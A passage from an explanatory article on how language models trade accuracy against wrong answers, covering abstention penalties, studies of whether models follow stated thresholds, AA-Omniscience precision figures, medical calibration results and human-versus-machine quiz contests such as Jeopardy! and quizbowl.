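| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. The break-even penalty is about 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and lower for the other three, so even a modest penalty for errors would make the check worthwhile.

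The researchers then stated the rule in each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, worded as the equivalent credit for abstaining.

| Score per 100 questions, rule stated | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0, with check | Penalty 1 | Penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

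With the rule stated, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining can't raise a score when errors carry no penalty, so at zero the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The gain of one or two points there comes from having a second attempt and is not evidence about abstention.

Stating the rule also raised scores without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 when the question mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty increased.

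However, they abstained far too rarely. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering nothing. Their precision was below the thresholds set by those penalties, 75% and 90% respectively.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Older models often ignored penalties completely. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three sets of questions with "I don't know" as an allowed answer. They stated a penalty for wrong answers of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, or none. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the models never abstained in about 70,000 replies, though they got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong.

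GPQA's harder science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them with no stated penalty and on 21% with a penalty of 100. On one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that the safest reply was "I don't know," but gave a wrong number.

Even when models respond to the scoring rule, they may respond to the wrong part of it. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told GPT-5 mini how many points it would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers made it guess, which showed what answer it had withheld. The threshold column in the table is calculated from these points.

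| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold for answering | Share of given answers that were wrong | Share of its correct answers that it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 91% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 had almost no effect. The share of wrong answers fell by a third when the reward for abstaining was 100 times as large, but abstaining then earned more than any answer could, so the model should have stopped answering altogether.

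Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. He tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training, on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The instructions in this table state a threshold of 75% unless noted.

| Instruction | Average share of questions abstained on |
|---|---|
| Rule as Kalai and colleagues worded it | 20% |
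| Same rule expressed as a point penalty | 24% |
| Two paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| Rule plus a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The value of the threshold had little effect on abstention, although a stricter threshold should increase it. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line in place and by 5.5 points without it. In one version, 40% of the questions got at least one answer at a stricter threshold after an abstention at a looser one, which wouldn't happen if the rule were applied to a fixed estimate of being right.

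The models might have abstained so often with the extra line because they rated almost all their answers as less than 50% likely to be right, in which case the threshold would have made little difference. To test whether they could apply the rule, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they scored 0.04. Two larger models did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely adjusted their abstentions when they had to judge for themselves how likely their answers were to be correct. These were all open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best commercial ones.

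Models may still have a usable sense of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones and asked each twice, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject did. The researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and on 7% when they raised it.

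However, when Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o explicit thresholds, its cut-off for answering was far too high. At a stated threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. Moon adds that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. With that option and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry," it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. This caution removed more right answers (about 34 per 100 questions) than wrong ones (about 23), and precision rose only from 64% to 69%.

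The 2024 model GPT-4o therefore abstained on more than half the questions in one study and on none of the medical questions in another. The questions and instructions both differed, but Moon's results suggest that the wording of the instructions alone can produce a gap of that size. Zong and colleagues found similar differences between models given the same instruction. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. If a model and people can all skip questions, a comparison of their scores may therefore partly reflect how the examiner worded the option to skip.

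Applying the threshold outside the model avoids some of these problems. Moon did this with recalibrated confidence, as Terven and colleagues had for Qwen3-14B. The share of questions answered then fell, as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when he recalibrated on TriviaQA and used that recalibration on PopQA, the method scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by answering nothing.

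### Training with penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues applied the penalty during training. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt problems with known answers and rewarding it only when it is right. The researchers instead gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong one, and trained a separate copy of the model for each value of L. This tests Kalai and colleagues' second claim more directly than a survey of leaderboards does, because only the scoring differs between the copies.

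The first experiments used logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. When a small Qwen model was trained with no penalty for wrong answers, it answered wrongly about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it gave wrong answers less than 2% of the time and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

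They repeated the experiment with a larger Qwen model on 2,538 difficult competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They also checked how often the copy trained without a penalty solved the problems on which each penalized copy usually abstained.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | Abstained problems that the unpenalized copy solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | n/a |
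| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 75.2% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about 0.17 correct answers. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points and errors by only 2.5, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 7.6 correct answers.

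The last column shows how much knowledge the abstentions hid. With a penalty of 10, the model usually abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalized copy solved the equivalent of 660 of them. Abstaining on the whole group was still correct under that penalty, because a 75% success rate is well below the 91% needed. A model with better judgment would have answered many of the 660 and skipped the rest. The researchers used the same problems to choose which stage of training to report, so the figures may slightly overstate the model's performance.

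Medical questions, which depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, were harder. A small Qwen model trained without a penalty answered nearly all the questions in MedMCQA, a multiple-choice set, and got 50% right. Training with a penalty of 5 raised precision to 87%, but the model answered only 7% of the questions. On MedQA, which it had not trained on, precision rose from 53% to 86%, and it answered only 6% of the questions. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on more than 99% of the questions in both sets. Training made the model reliable on the few questions where it was strong but did not give it more medical knowledge.

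Mohamadi and colleagues also used the separate copies in sequence, passing each MATH problem to the most cautious copy first and moving to a less cautious one whenever a copy abstained. When the sequence stopped before the unpenalized copy, it got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong. This matched the unpenalized copy's accuracy with about 40% fewer errors, though the copy trained with a penalty of 1 did nearly as well by itself.

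Training a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the user states has proved much harder. When the researchers varied the penalty during training and included it in each problem, abstention changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not in its training, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the questions raised the share it answered at a threshold of 75% from 5% to 93%.

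## Benchmarks that let models decline to answer

Some benchmarks, including SimpleQA, count abstentions separately from wrong answers, so readers can calculate precision from the published results. In the SimpleQA results that OpenAI reported in 2025, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but much lower precision (24% against 46%).

OpenAI also said that some models got nearly every SimpleQA question right, presumably with the help of web search. A model that can answer every question on a test has no reason to abstain, so testing whether it would abstain requires harder questions.

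### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics when it launched in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent built on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and to revise or discard ambiguous ones. Each answer is short and exact, such as a name, a date or a number. Models have no web search, and their instructions state that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. The instructions don't specify how much better, so the benchmark does not have an open rubric.

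A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A model that says it doesn't know gets "not attempted" even if it then suggests possible answers. TruthfulQA treated a hedged guess as a claim, so precision on the two tests is not directly comparable.

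Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, the net score (which it also calls the Omniscience Index) and the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partially correct or not attempted.

At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty from 1 to 0.5. In practice, the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

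The table shows four of the launch results. The last two columns were calculated from the first two.

| November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 42% |

In 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, because it made fewer errors. Among models with published weights, larger ones generally had higher accuracy but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, so they were not reliably better at declining to answer.

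### Why a high hallucination rate can go with few errors

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, less than a third of GPT-5's, but when it did answer, it was no more likely than GPT-5 to be right. Haiku usually declined when it couldn't answer correctly, but it could answer so few questions correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones.

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it has to be combined with accuracy to find out how often the model was wrong:

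error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

precision = accuracy ÷ (accuracy + error rate)

The second formula ignores partially correct answers. This table shows the precision that results from different combinations.

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 22% |
| 40% | 87% | 57% | 43% |
| 60% | 94% | 75% | 63% |
| 80% | 98% | 89% | 82% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

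A model with 95% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 90% gives fewer wrong answers (4.5 per 100 questions) than a model with 20% accuracy and a rate of 10% (8 per 100). A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 99 right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because its one error is its only response that was not correct.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is its 20 errors divided by the 60 questions it didn't get right, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had skipped, it makes the same 20 errors, but its rate rises to 20 ÷ 40 = 50%. Its precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, also rises, from 67% to 75%.

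The hallucination rate is useful for studying what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, but someone deciding whether to believe an answer still needs to know the precision.

### Precision on version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. The new version is slightly harder, with net scores lower by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6.

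Artificial Analysis doesn't list precision among its measures, but any two of the three it reports are enough to work it out. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions. Its precision was 68 ÷ (68 + 22) = 76%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy, then

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54

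which gives an accuracy of about 59%, an error rate of just under 5% and a precision of 93%.

| Version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than any other model then listed, but about 1 in 4 of its answers was wrong, compared with 1 in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Per 100 questions, it gave 27 more answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, about 9 of them right and 17 wrong. The two models would therefore score the same if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost about 0.54. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who thinks an error does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is probably better for someone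 who thinks it does more harm than that.

Because the published figures are whole numbers, rounding could put Claude Fable 5.1's precision between about 75% and 76%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's between 92% and 93%. The calculation also leaves out partial answers, which affect the precisions more than rounding does. Artificial Analysis doesn't include their number in its summary figures. If they made up 4% of responses and we counted them as incorrect, the two precisions would fall to about 72% and 87%, and the order of the models would stay the same.

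Less is known about the other leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 at its maximum effort setting. Its accuracy was not among the top three, so it can't have been much above 66%, which means its precision was at least 78%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its precision was higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's 93% only if its accuracy was above about 34%.

Still, scores have risen sharply in a year. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and the model that earned it was right in 54% of its answers. When Artificial Analysis announced version 1.1 in October 2026, the best score was 48, from Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 54 and was right in 93% of its answers, on slightly harder questions than those of 2025.

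Two companies have since released newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026). Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had one of 55%. The article gives no accuracy figure for either, but if the ranking included Claude Fable 5.1, Astra's accuracy was at least about 68%. Even with a hallucination rate of 59%, Astra would then have been wrong on no more than 19% of the questions, and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, would have been at least 78%.

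Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. Kalai and colleagues wanted this kind of change, because a model can now improve its place on a prominent leaderboard by abstaining instead of being wrong. But suppose Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 1% of the test's questions, all of which it had previously skipped. Its accuracy would rise by 1 point, and its hallucination rate would rise by about 2. If "non-hallucination" is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the two changes cancel at these weights and the model gets no credit for what it learned, a problem the net score doesn't have.

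### Hard questions and missing human scores

Jackson and colleagues report no human scores, so AA-Omniscience only compares models with each other. They aimed for questions that only an expert could answer, and nobody is an expert in all 42 topics. One person would therefore probably have very low accuracy, while a panel of specialists might do well. Precision is harder to guess in both cases because it would depend on how well people judged what they knew.

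A researcher could give specialists the public questions, but there were only 600 at launch, or about 14 per topic. Jackson and colleagues warn that the public set is too small for reliable results by domain or topic, even for models.

The precision figures also don't estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, because Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from several companies and used the results to make sure the final set was difficult. This kind of selection can lower a score a great deal. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions on an ordinary test and gets 950 right. An examiner who wants a harder test keeps all 50 questions the model got wrong and one in ten of those it got right. The model now gets 95 out of 145 right, so its precision drops from 95% to 66% although it knows just as much as before. Jackson and colleagues' selection was less crude, but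 it would push scores in the same direction.

Other differences could make models more or less reliable in ordinary use than in testing. Many chatbots can search the web, which should help. But users rarely tell a chatbot that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one, and they often want several paragraphs, which leave more room for error than a name or a date. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the scores may overstate what a model knows about other places.

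### Accuracy and calibration on medical questions

A model that answers every question can still help users avoid errors if it reports its confidence. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. Six models answered each question and then rated their certainty from 0 to 100. The table gives each model's expected calibration error (lower is better).

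| | Accuracy | Rank | Calibration error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 1 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 2 | 0.094 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 3 | 0.060 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 4 | 0.091 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 5 | 0.127 | 6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 6 | 0.092 | 4 |

Gemini 2.5 came second on accuracy but fifth on calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third on accuracy and first on calibration. Its calibration lead over GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful, because with only 100 questions per specialty, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an error of 0.02 or more. Its larger lead over Gemini 2.5 is better evidence that the two rankings can differ. Some of that lead may still come from how the models use the confidence scale, as Boie and colleagues point out, since one model may report 90 where an equally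 confident model reports 80.

Calibration also varied by specialty. The average error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A doctor who finds a model's 90% confidence reliable in dermatology therefore can't assume it is reliable in preventive medicine.

A calibration error of 0.10 doesn't mean that at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues interpret it that way. A model that is always right but reports only 90% confidence has the same error. Calibration error also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so these results can't show which model would gain most from withholding its least certain answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may rank differently.

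### Right once and right every time

All these tests count how often a model is right across many different questions, but users may also care whether it gives a right answer every time they ask. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter in each word. The questions come in families of four closely related ones, and each model tried them repeatedly.

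The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to get all four questions in a family right on every try, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average. The highest score was 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra. All five models passed every family when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions correctly but didn't do so every time.

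The stricter rule inevitably lowers scores somewhat, because it gives a model more chances to fail. But the models did better than they would have if their errors had been random. In that case, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass about 78% of families with two tries at each of the four questions, and fewer with more tries. The five best models' errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families. A user whose questions resemble those families will see far more errors than the 2% to 4% average suggests, while other users may see almost none. Asking the same question twice would expose some of the errors, as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used on SimpleQA.

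The result has limited bearing on factual knowledge because mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounted objects. More reasoning time helped much less with these mistakes than with text.

Kelly and colleagues also built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers had to agree that such a failure would be surprising. The models' error rate on easy questions in general is therefore probably lower than 2% to 4%. Google is running a public contest until December 15, 2026 to find more easy questions that models still get wrong. If Google adds them to the test, scores could fall even if the models haven't changed.

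## Quiz contests between people and machines

AA-Omniscience has no human scores, and many human baselines for other tests come from people who had to answer every question. Buzzer quizzes avoid both problems. Contestants press a button only when they want to answer and lose points for wrong answers, so game records show how often people chose to answer and how often they were right. Computers have played these games against people for more than 15 years.

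### When to press the buzzer

In the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, three contestants compete to answer clues worth different amounts of money. The host reads a clue aloud, and the first contestant to buzz may answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so the penalty is 1 and the answer threshold is 50%. Watson, the computer IBM built to play the game, used the same threshold by default, as Lenchner explains in *Knowing what it knows*.

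Rivals complicate the calculation, because the points that one contestant passes up may go to another. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, calculated that an average contestant early in a game should buzz if at least 43% likely to be right. Once both rivals have answered wrongly, the threshold returns to 50%, since nobody else can take the points. Near the end of a game, if Watson was ahead and could lose only by answering wrongly, it did not buzz, however high its confidence. A contestant who doesn't buzz may therefore still know the answer.

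In quizbowl, a quiz for school and university teams, each question is a paragraph of clues that start out obscure and become easy. Either team may interrupt at any point. A right answer earns 10 points, and a wrong interruption loses 5. Under the *Rules Overview* (2026) of QANTA, a series of quizbowl competitions for people and computers, a wrong interruption also shuts the team out of the rest of the question. On points alone, interrupting is worthwhile for a player who is more than 33% sure. But unlike in most tests, a player who stays silent can still answer later, so one who is 40% sure can wait for an easier clue, at the risk that the other team answers first.

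### Watson and the *Jeopardy!* champions

In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) analyzed nearly 2,000 past games of *Jeopardy!* to find out how good Watson had to be. Winners answered 40% to 50% of the clues on average (their coverage) and got 85% to 95% of those right (their precision). Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right.

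Each person's game gave a single point, but Watson attached a confidence to every answer, so the IBM team could draw a whole risk–coverage curve for it, plotting precision instead of risk. They used more than 2,000 clues that Watson had not seen. An older IBM system had got only 47% right on the 5% of clues where it was most confident. By 2010, Watson's curve passed through the cloud of winners' points, with a precision of about 85% when it answered 70% of the clues. Its accuracy on all the clues was roughly two-thirds, so the answers it withheld at 70% coverage included two or three wrong ones for every right one.

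Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged a flaw in this comparison. Watson could answer any clue in the test, but people on the show could answer only if they beat two rivals to the buzzer. If three equally quick contestants all knew every answer, each would get a third of the clues and appear on the chart with 33% coverage. The human points therefore understate how many clues the winners could have answered. The choice of winners probably has the opposite effect, since people tend to win on days when they do unusually well.

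Tesauro and colleagues later estimated what share of clues contestants try to answer and how often they are right. The records show only who answered, because a contestant who didn't buzz looks the same as one who buzzed too late. The researchers therefore simulated contests in which everyone is equally quick on the buzzer and each person attempts a certain share of the clues with a certain precision. They chose the values that best reproduced the outcomes of more than 150,000 real clues, allowing for contestants' tendency to know the same things. They made separate estimates for the 100 players with the most wins and for the top ten. The last two columns here were calculated from the first two.

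| | Clues attempted | Precision | Right per 100 clues | Wrong per 100 clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestants (estimate) | 61% | 87% | 53.1 | 7.9 |
| 100 best players (estimate) | 80% | 89% | 71.2 | 8.8 |
| Ten best players (estimate) | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78.2 | 7.3 |
| Watson in 2010 | 70% | 85% | 59.5 | 10.5 |

On the corrected figures, the best players beat the Watson of 2010 on both accuracy and precision, so they would outscore it at any penalty for errors. On the uncorrected figures, Jennings answered 57 clues in 100 correctly, slightly fewer than Watson, but had the higher precision. That resembles the invented ten-field exam, in which the machine is ahead on accuracy and the expert is ahead on precision. After the correction, only average contestants fit this pattern. Watson got about 6 more clues right than they did and 3 more wrong, and the contestants would outscore it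 if the penalty for an error exceeded about 2.5.

These estimates depend on a very simple model of how people play, but the model predicted later match results well. By the fall of 2010 IBM had improved Watson considerably, and it won 39 of 55 practice games against strong former champions. In February 2011 it beat Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, on television, scoring 77,147 to their 24,000 and 21,600.

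The victories are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem, because speed and strategy also helped Watson. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson would buzz in first about 70% of the time when competing for the buzzer with two of the very best players. In their simulations, better methods of betting, choosing clues and timing the buzzer raised its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, with no change in its knowledge.

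### GRACE

Quizbowl has since become the main setting for such contests. In 2017 a computer system from the Universities of Maryland and Colorado beat a volunteer team of students 260 to 215, according to UMIACS's *UMD Computerized System Beats Human Quiz Bowl Team at Atlanta Exhibition* (2017). In 2019 four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat a computer 190 to 160. Terp's *Can AI and People Play Nice* reports that the computer was at least as quick and accurate as the champions on straightforward facts, such as the melting point of an element, but had trouble with indirect clues.

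In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) used quizbowl to compare people with language models. Experienced writers produced 243 questions, each with at least five sentences of progressively easier clues. As they wrote, they could see what GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, would answer after each sentence. They were told to keep the model from answering correctly until the second-to-last sentence or later, while making sure most people could answer by the end.

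Seventeen teams of trivia players then played 93 matches. In 38, two human teams played each other, and in the other 55 a human team played GPT-4, GPT-4o or Mistral-7B, a small open model. The researchers worked out the models' buzzes in advance by giving each model the first clue, then the first two, and so on, and recording its best guess each time. A model buzzed once the probability it assigned to the words of its guess passed a cut-off, about 97% for both GPT models.

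The questions were hard for the models. This table gives the share of guesses that were right, whether or not the model would have buzzed.

| Share of clues revealed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7% | 24% | 31% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 23% | 32% | 43% | 54% |

The best quarter of the human players were more accurate than the models. The other three quarters were less accurate than GPT-4 and GPT-4o for most of a question, but even these groups usually had a better balance of correct to incorrect buzzes. The GPT models buzzed wrongly more often than the human teams, especially early in a question, when few clues were available. The top quarter of teams' rate of correct buzzes peaked at more than twice the best model's.

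This fits the idea that models can have more knowledge than most people but worse judgment about when to use it. However, the two measurements come from different groups. The live matches recorded when teams buzzed but not what they would have guessed at other times, so Sung and colleagues measured accuracy by surveying 15 players individually. Each "quarter" in the accuracy comparison was therefore only about four people.

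### Separating the decision to buzz from knowledge

A team's precision in a match can be low because the team knows little, or because it knows a good deal but buzzes at the wrong moments. To separate these causes, Sung and colleagues looked at how often players buzz when their current guess is right and how often they buzz when it is wrong.

The survey made this possible. The 15 players each answered 35 to 40 questions, and after every clue they wrote down their best guess and said whether they would buzz. If a player's guess is right after ten clues and she would buzz after six of them, her rate of buzzing when right is 60%, however many questions she can answer. Someone who always buzzes has a rate of 100% both when right and when wrong, so good judgment requires buzzing often when right and rarely when wrong. The researchers ignored everything after a player's first buzz, since later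 guesses would not count in a real game.

On most questions, people were more than 50% likely to buzz when their guess was right, while the models stayed below 45%. People were also usually less likely to buzz when their guess was wrong. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to buzz on a right guess and the models less likely.

A different cut-off would not remove the gap between the models and people. Lowering it would make the models buzz more often on both right and wrong guesses, and raising it would make them buzz less often on both, whereas people buzzed more often than the models on right guesses and less often on wrong ones. The cut-off may still have suited these questions poorly, because the researchers had set it using earlier questions that nobody had designed to defeat a model, and a cut-off chosen on one set of questions can fail on another.

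The method does not completely separate judgment from knowledge. A correct guess after one obscure clue may be little more than a hunch, and a player is right not to buzz on it. If the models made more lucky early guesses than people did, they should have buzzed on a smaller share of their correct guesses. The survey was also slow and tedious, and one participant called it "remarkably hard," so the players may have behaved differently than they would in a match.

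Sung and colleagues also propose a score called CalScore, which they describe as a measure of calibration error. At each clue, a model's confidence counts in its favor if its guess is right and against it if the guess is wrong. Clues count for more when few people have answered correctly by then, because users are less likely to notice a confident error on something they don't know themselves. All six models the researchers scored did worse with this weighting than without it.

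CalScore also penalizes ignorance, so it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A model that always states 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. But without the human weighting, its right and wrong guesses cancel out, and it gets the same score as a model that always states zero confidence.

### The matches that GPT-4o won

GPT-4o, the best model in GRACE, did better than the overall findings suggest. Its ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes was slightly better than people's in every subject category, while GPT-4's was worse in all of them. The models ranked similarly in QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*. Across the three sites, GPT-4o won 14 of its 18 games against human teams, GPT-4 won 9 of 18 and Mistral won 3 of 20. So the claim that people buzz more wisely than models holds for the strongest teams and for the average of the models, but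 not for a typical team against GPT-4o.

Differences among people mattered as much as differences between people and models. All the participants were experienced players, and those who answered a survey had played quizbowl for an average of 5.5 years, yet the strong teams still did far better than the weak ones. Sung and colleagues conclude that the choice of people can decide the outcome of such a comparison. Most people would presumably do worse than any of these teams.

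The questions put the models at a disadvantage, because the writers had rejected clues that let GPT-3.5 answer too early, and later models from the same company may share some of its weaknesses. On an older set of quizbowl questions, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time after 60% of the clues, compared with 31% in GRACE. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often these models got ordinary questions wrong, but better evidence of their judgment, since a model can still decline to buzz when its answer to a hard question would be wrong.

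Some of the errors were also unlike human ones. On a question about the treatise *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. No human player gave an answer so far from the right one. Such answers are less harmful than plausible mistakes because people can easily reject them, but a well-calibrated model would not have buzzed in with them.

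### People and AI on the same team

In the next contests, people and AI systems played on the same teams. In June 2025, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games. Gor, Sung and colleagues analyze these games in *AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026). Each team had up to three people and two AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the 16 available agents, using models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

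Each game had tossups and bonuses. Any person or agent could buzz in during a tossup, interrupting the question, without consulting the rest of the team. The team that answered correctly then got a bonus, a question in three parts. For each part, the people gave their own answer, then saw both agents' suggestions and decided on a final answer.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tossups: precision when they buzzed | 80.0% | 70.6% |
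| Bonuses: accuracy before working together | 42.8% | 59.4% |

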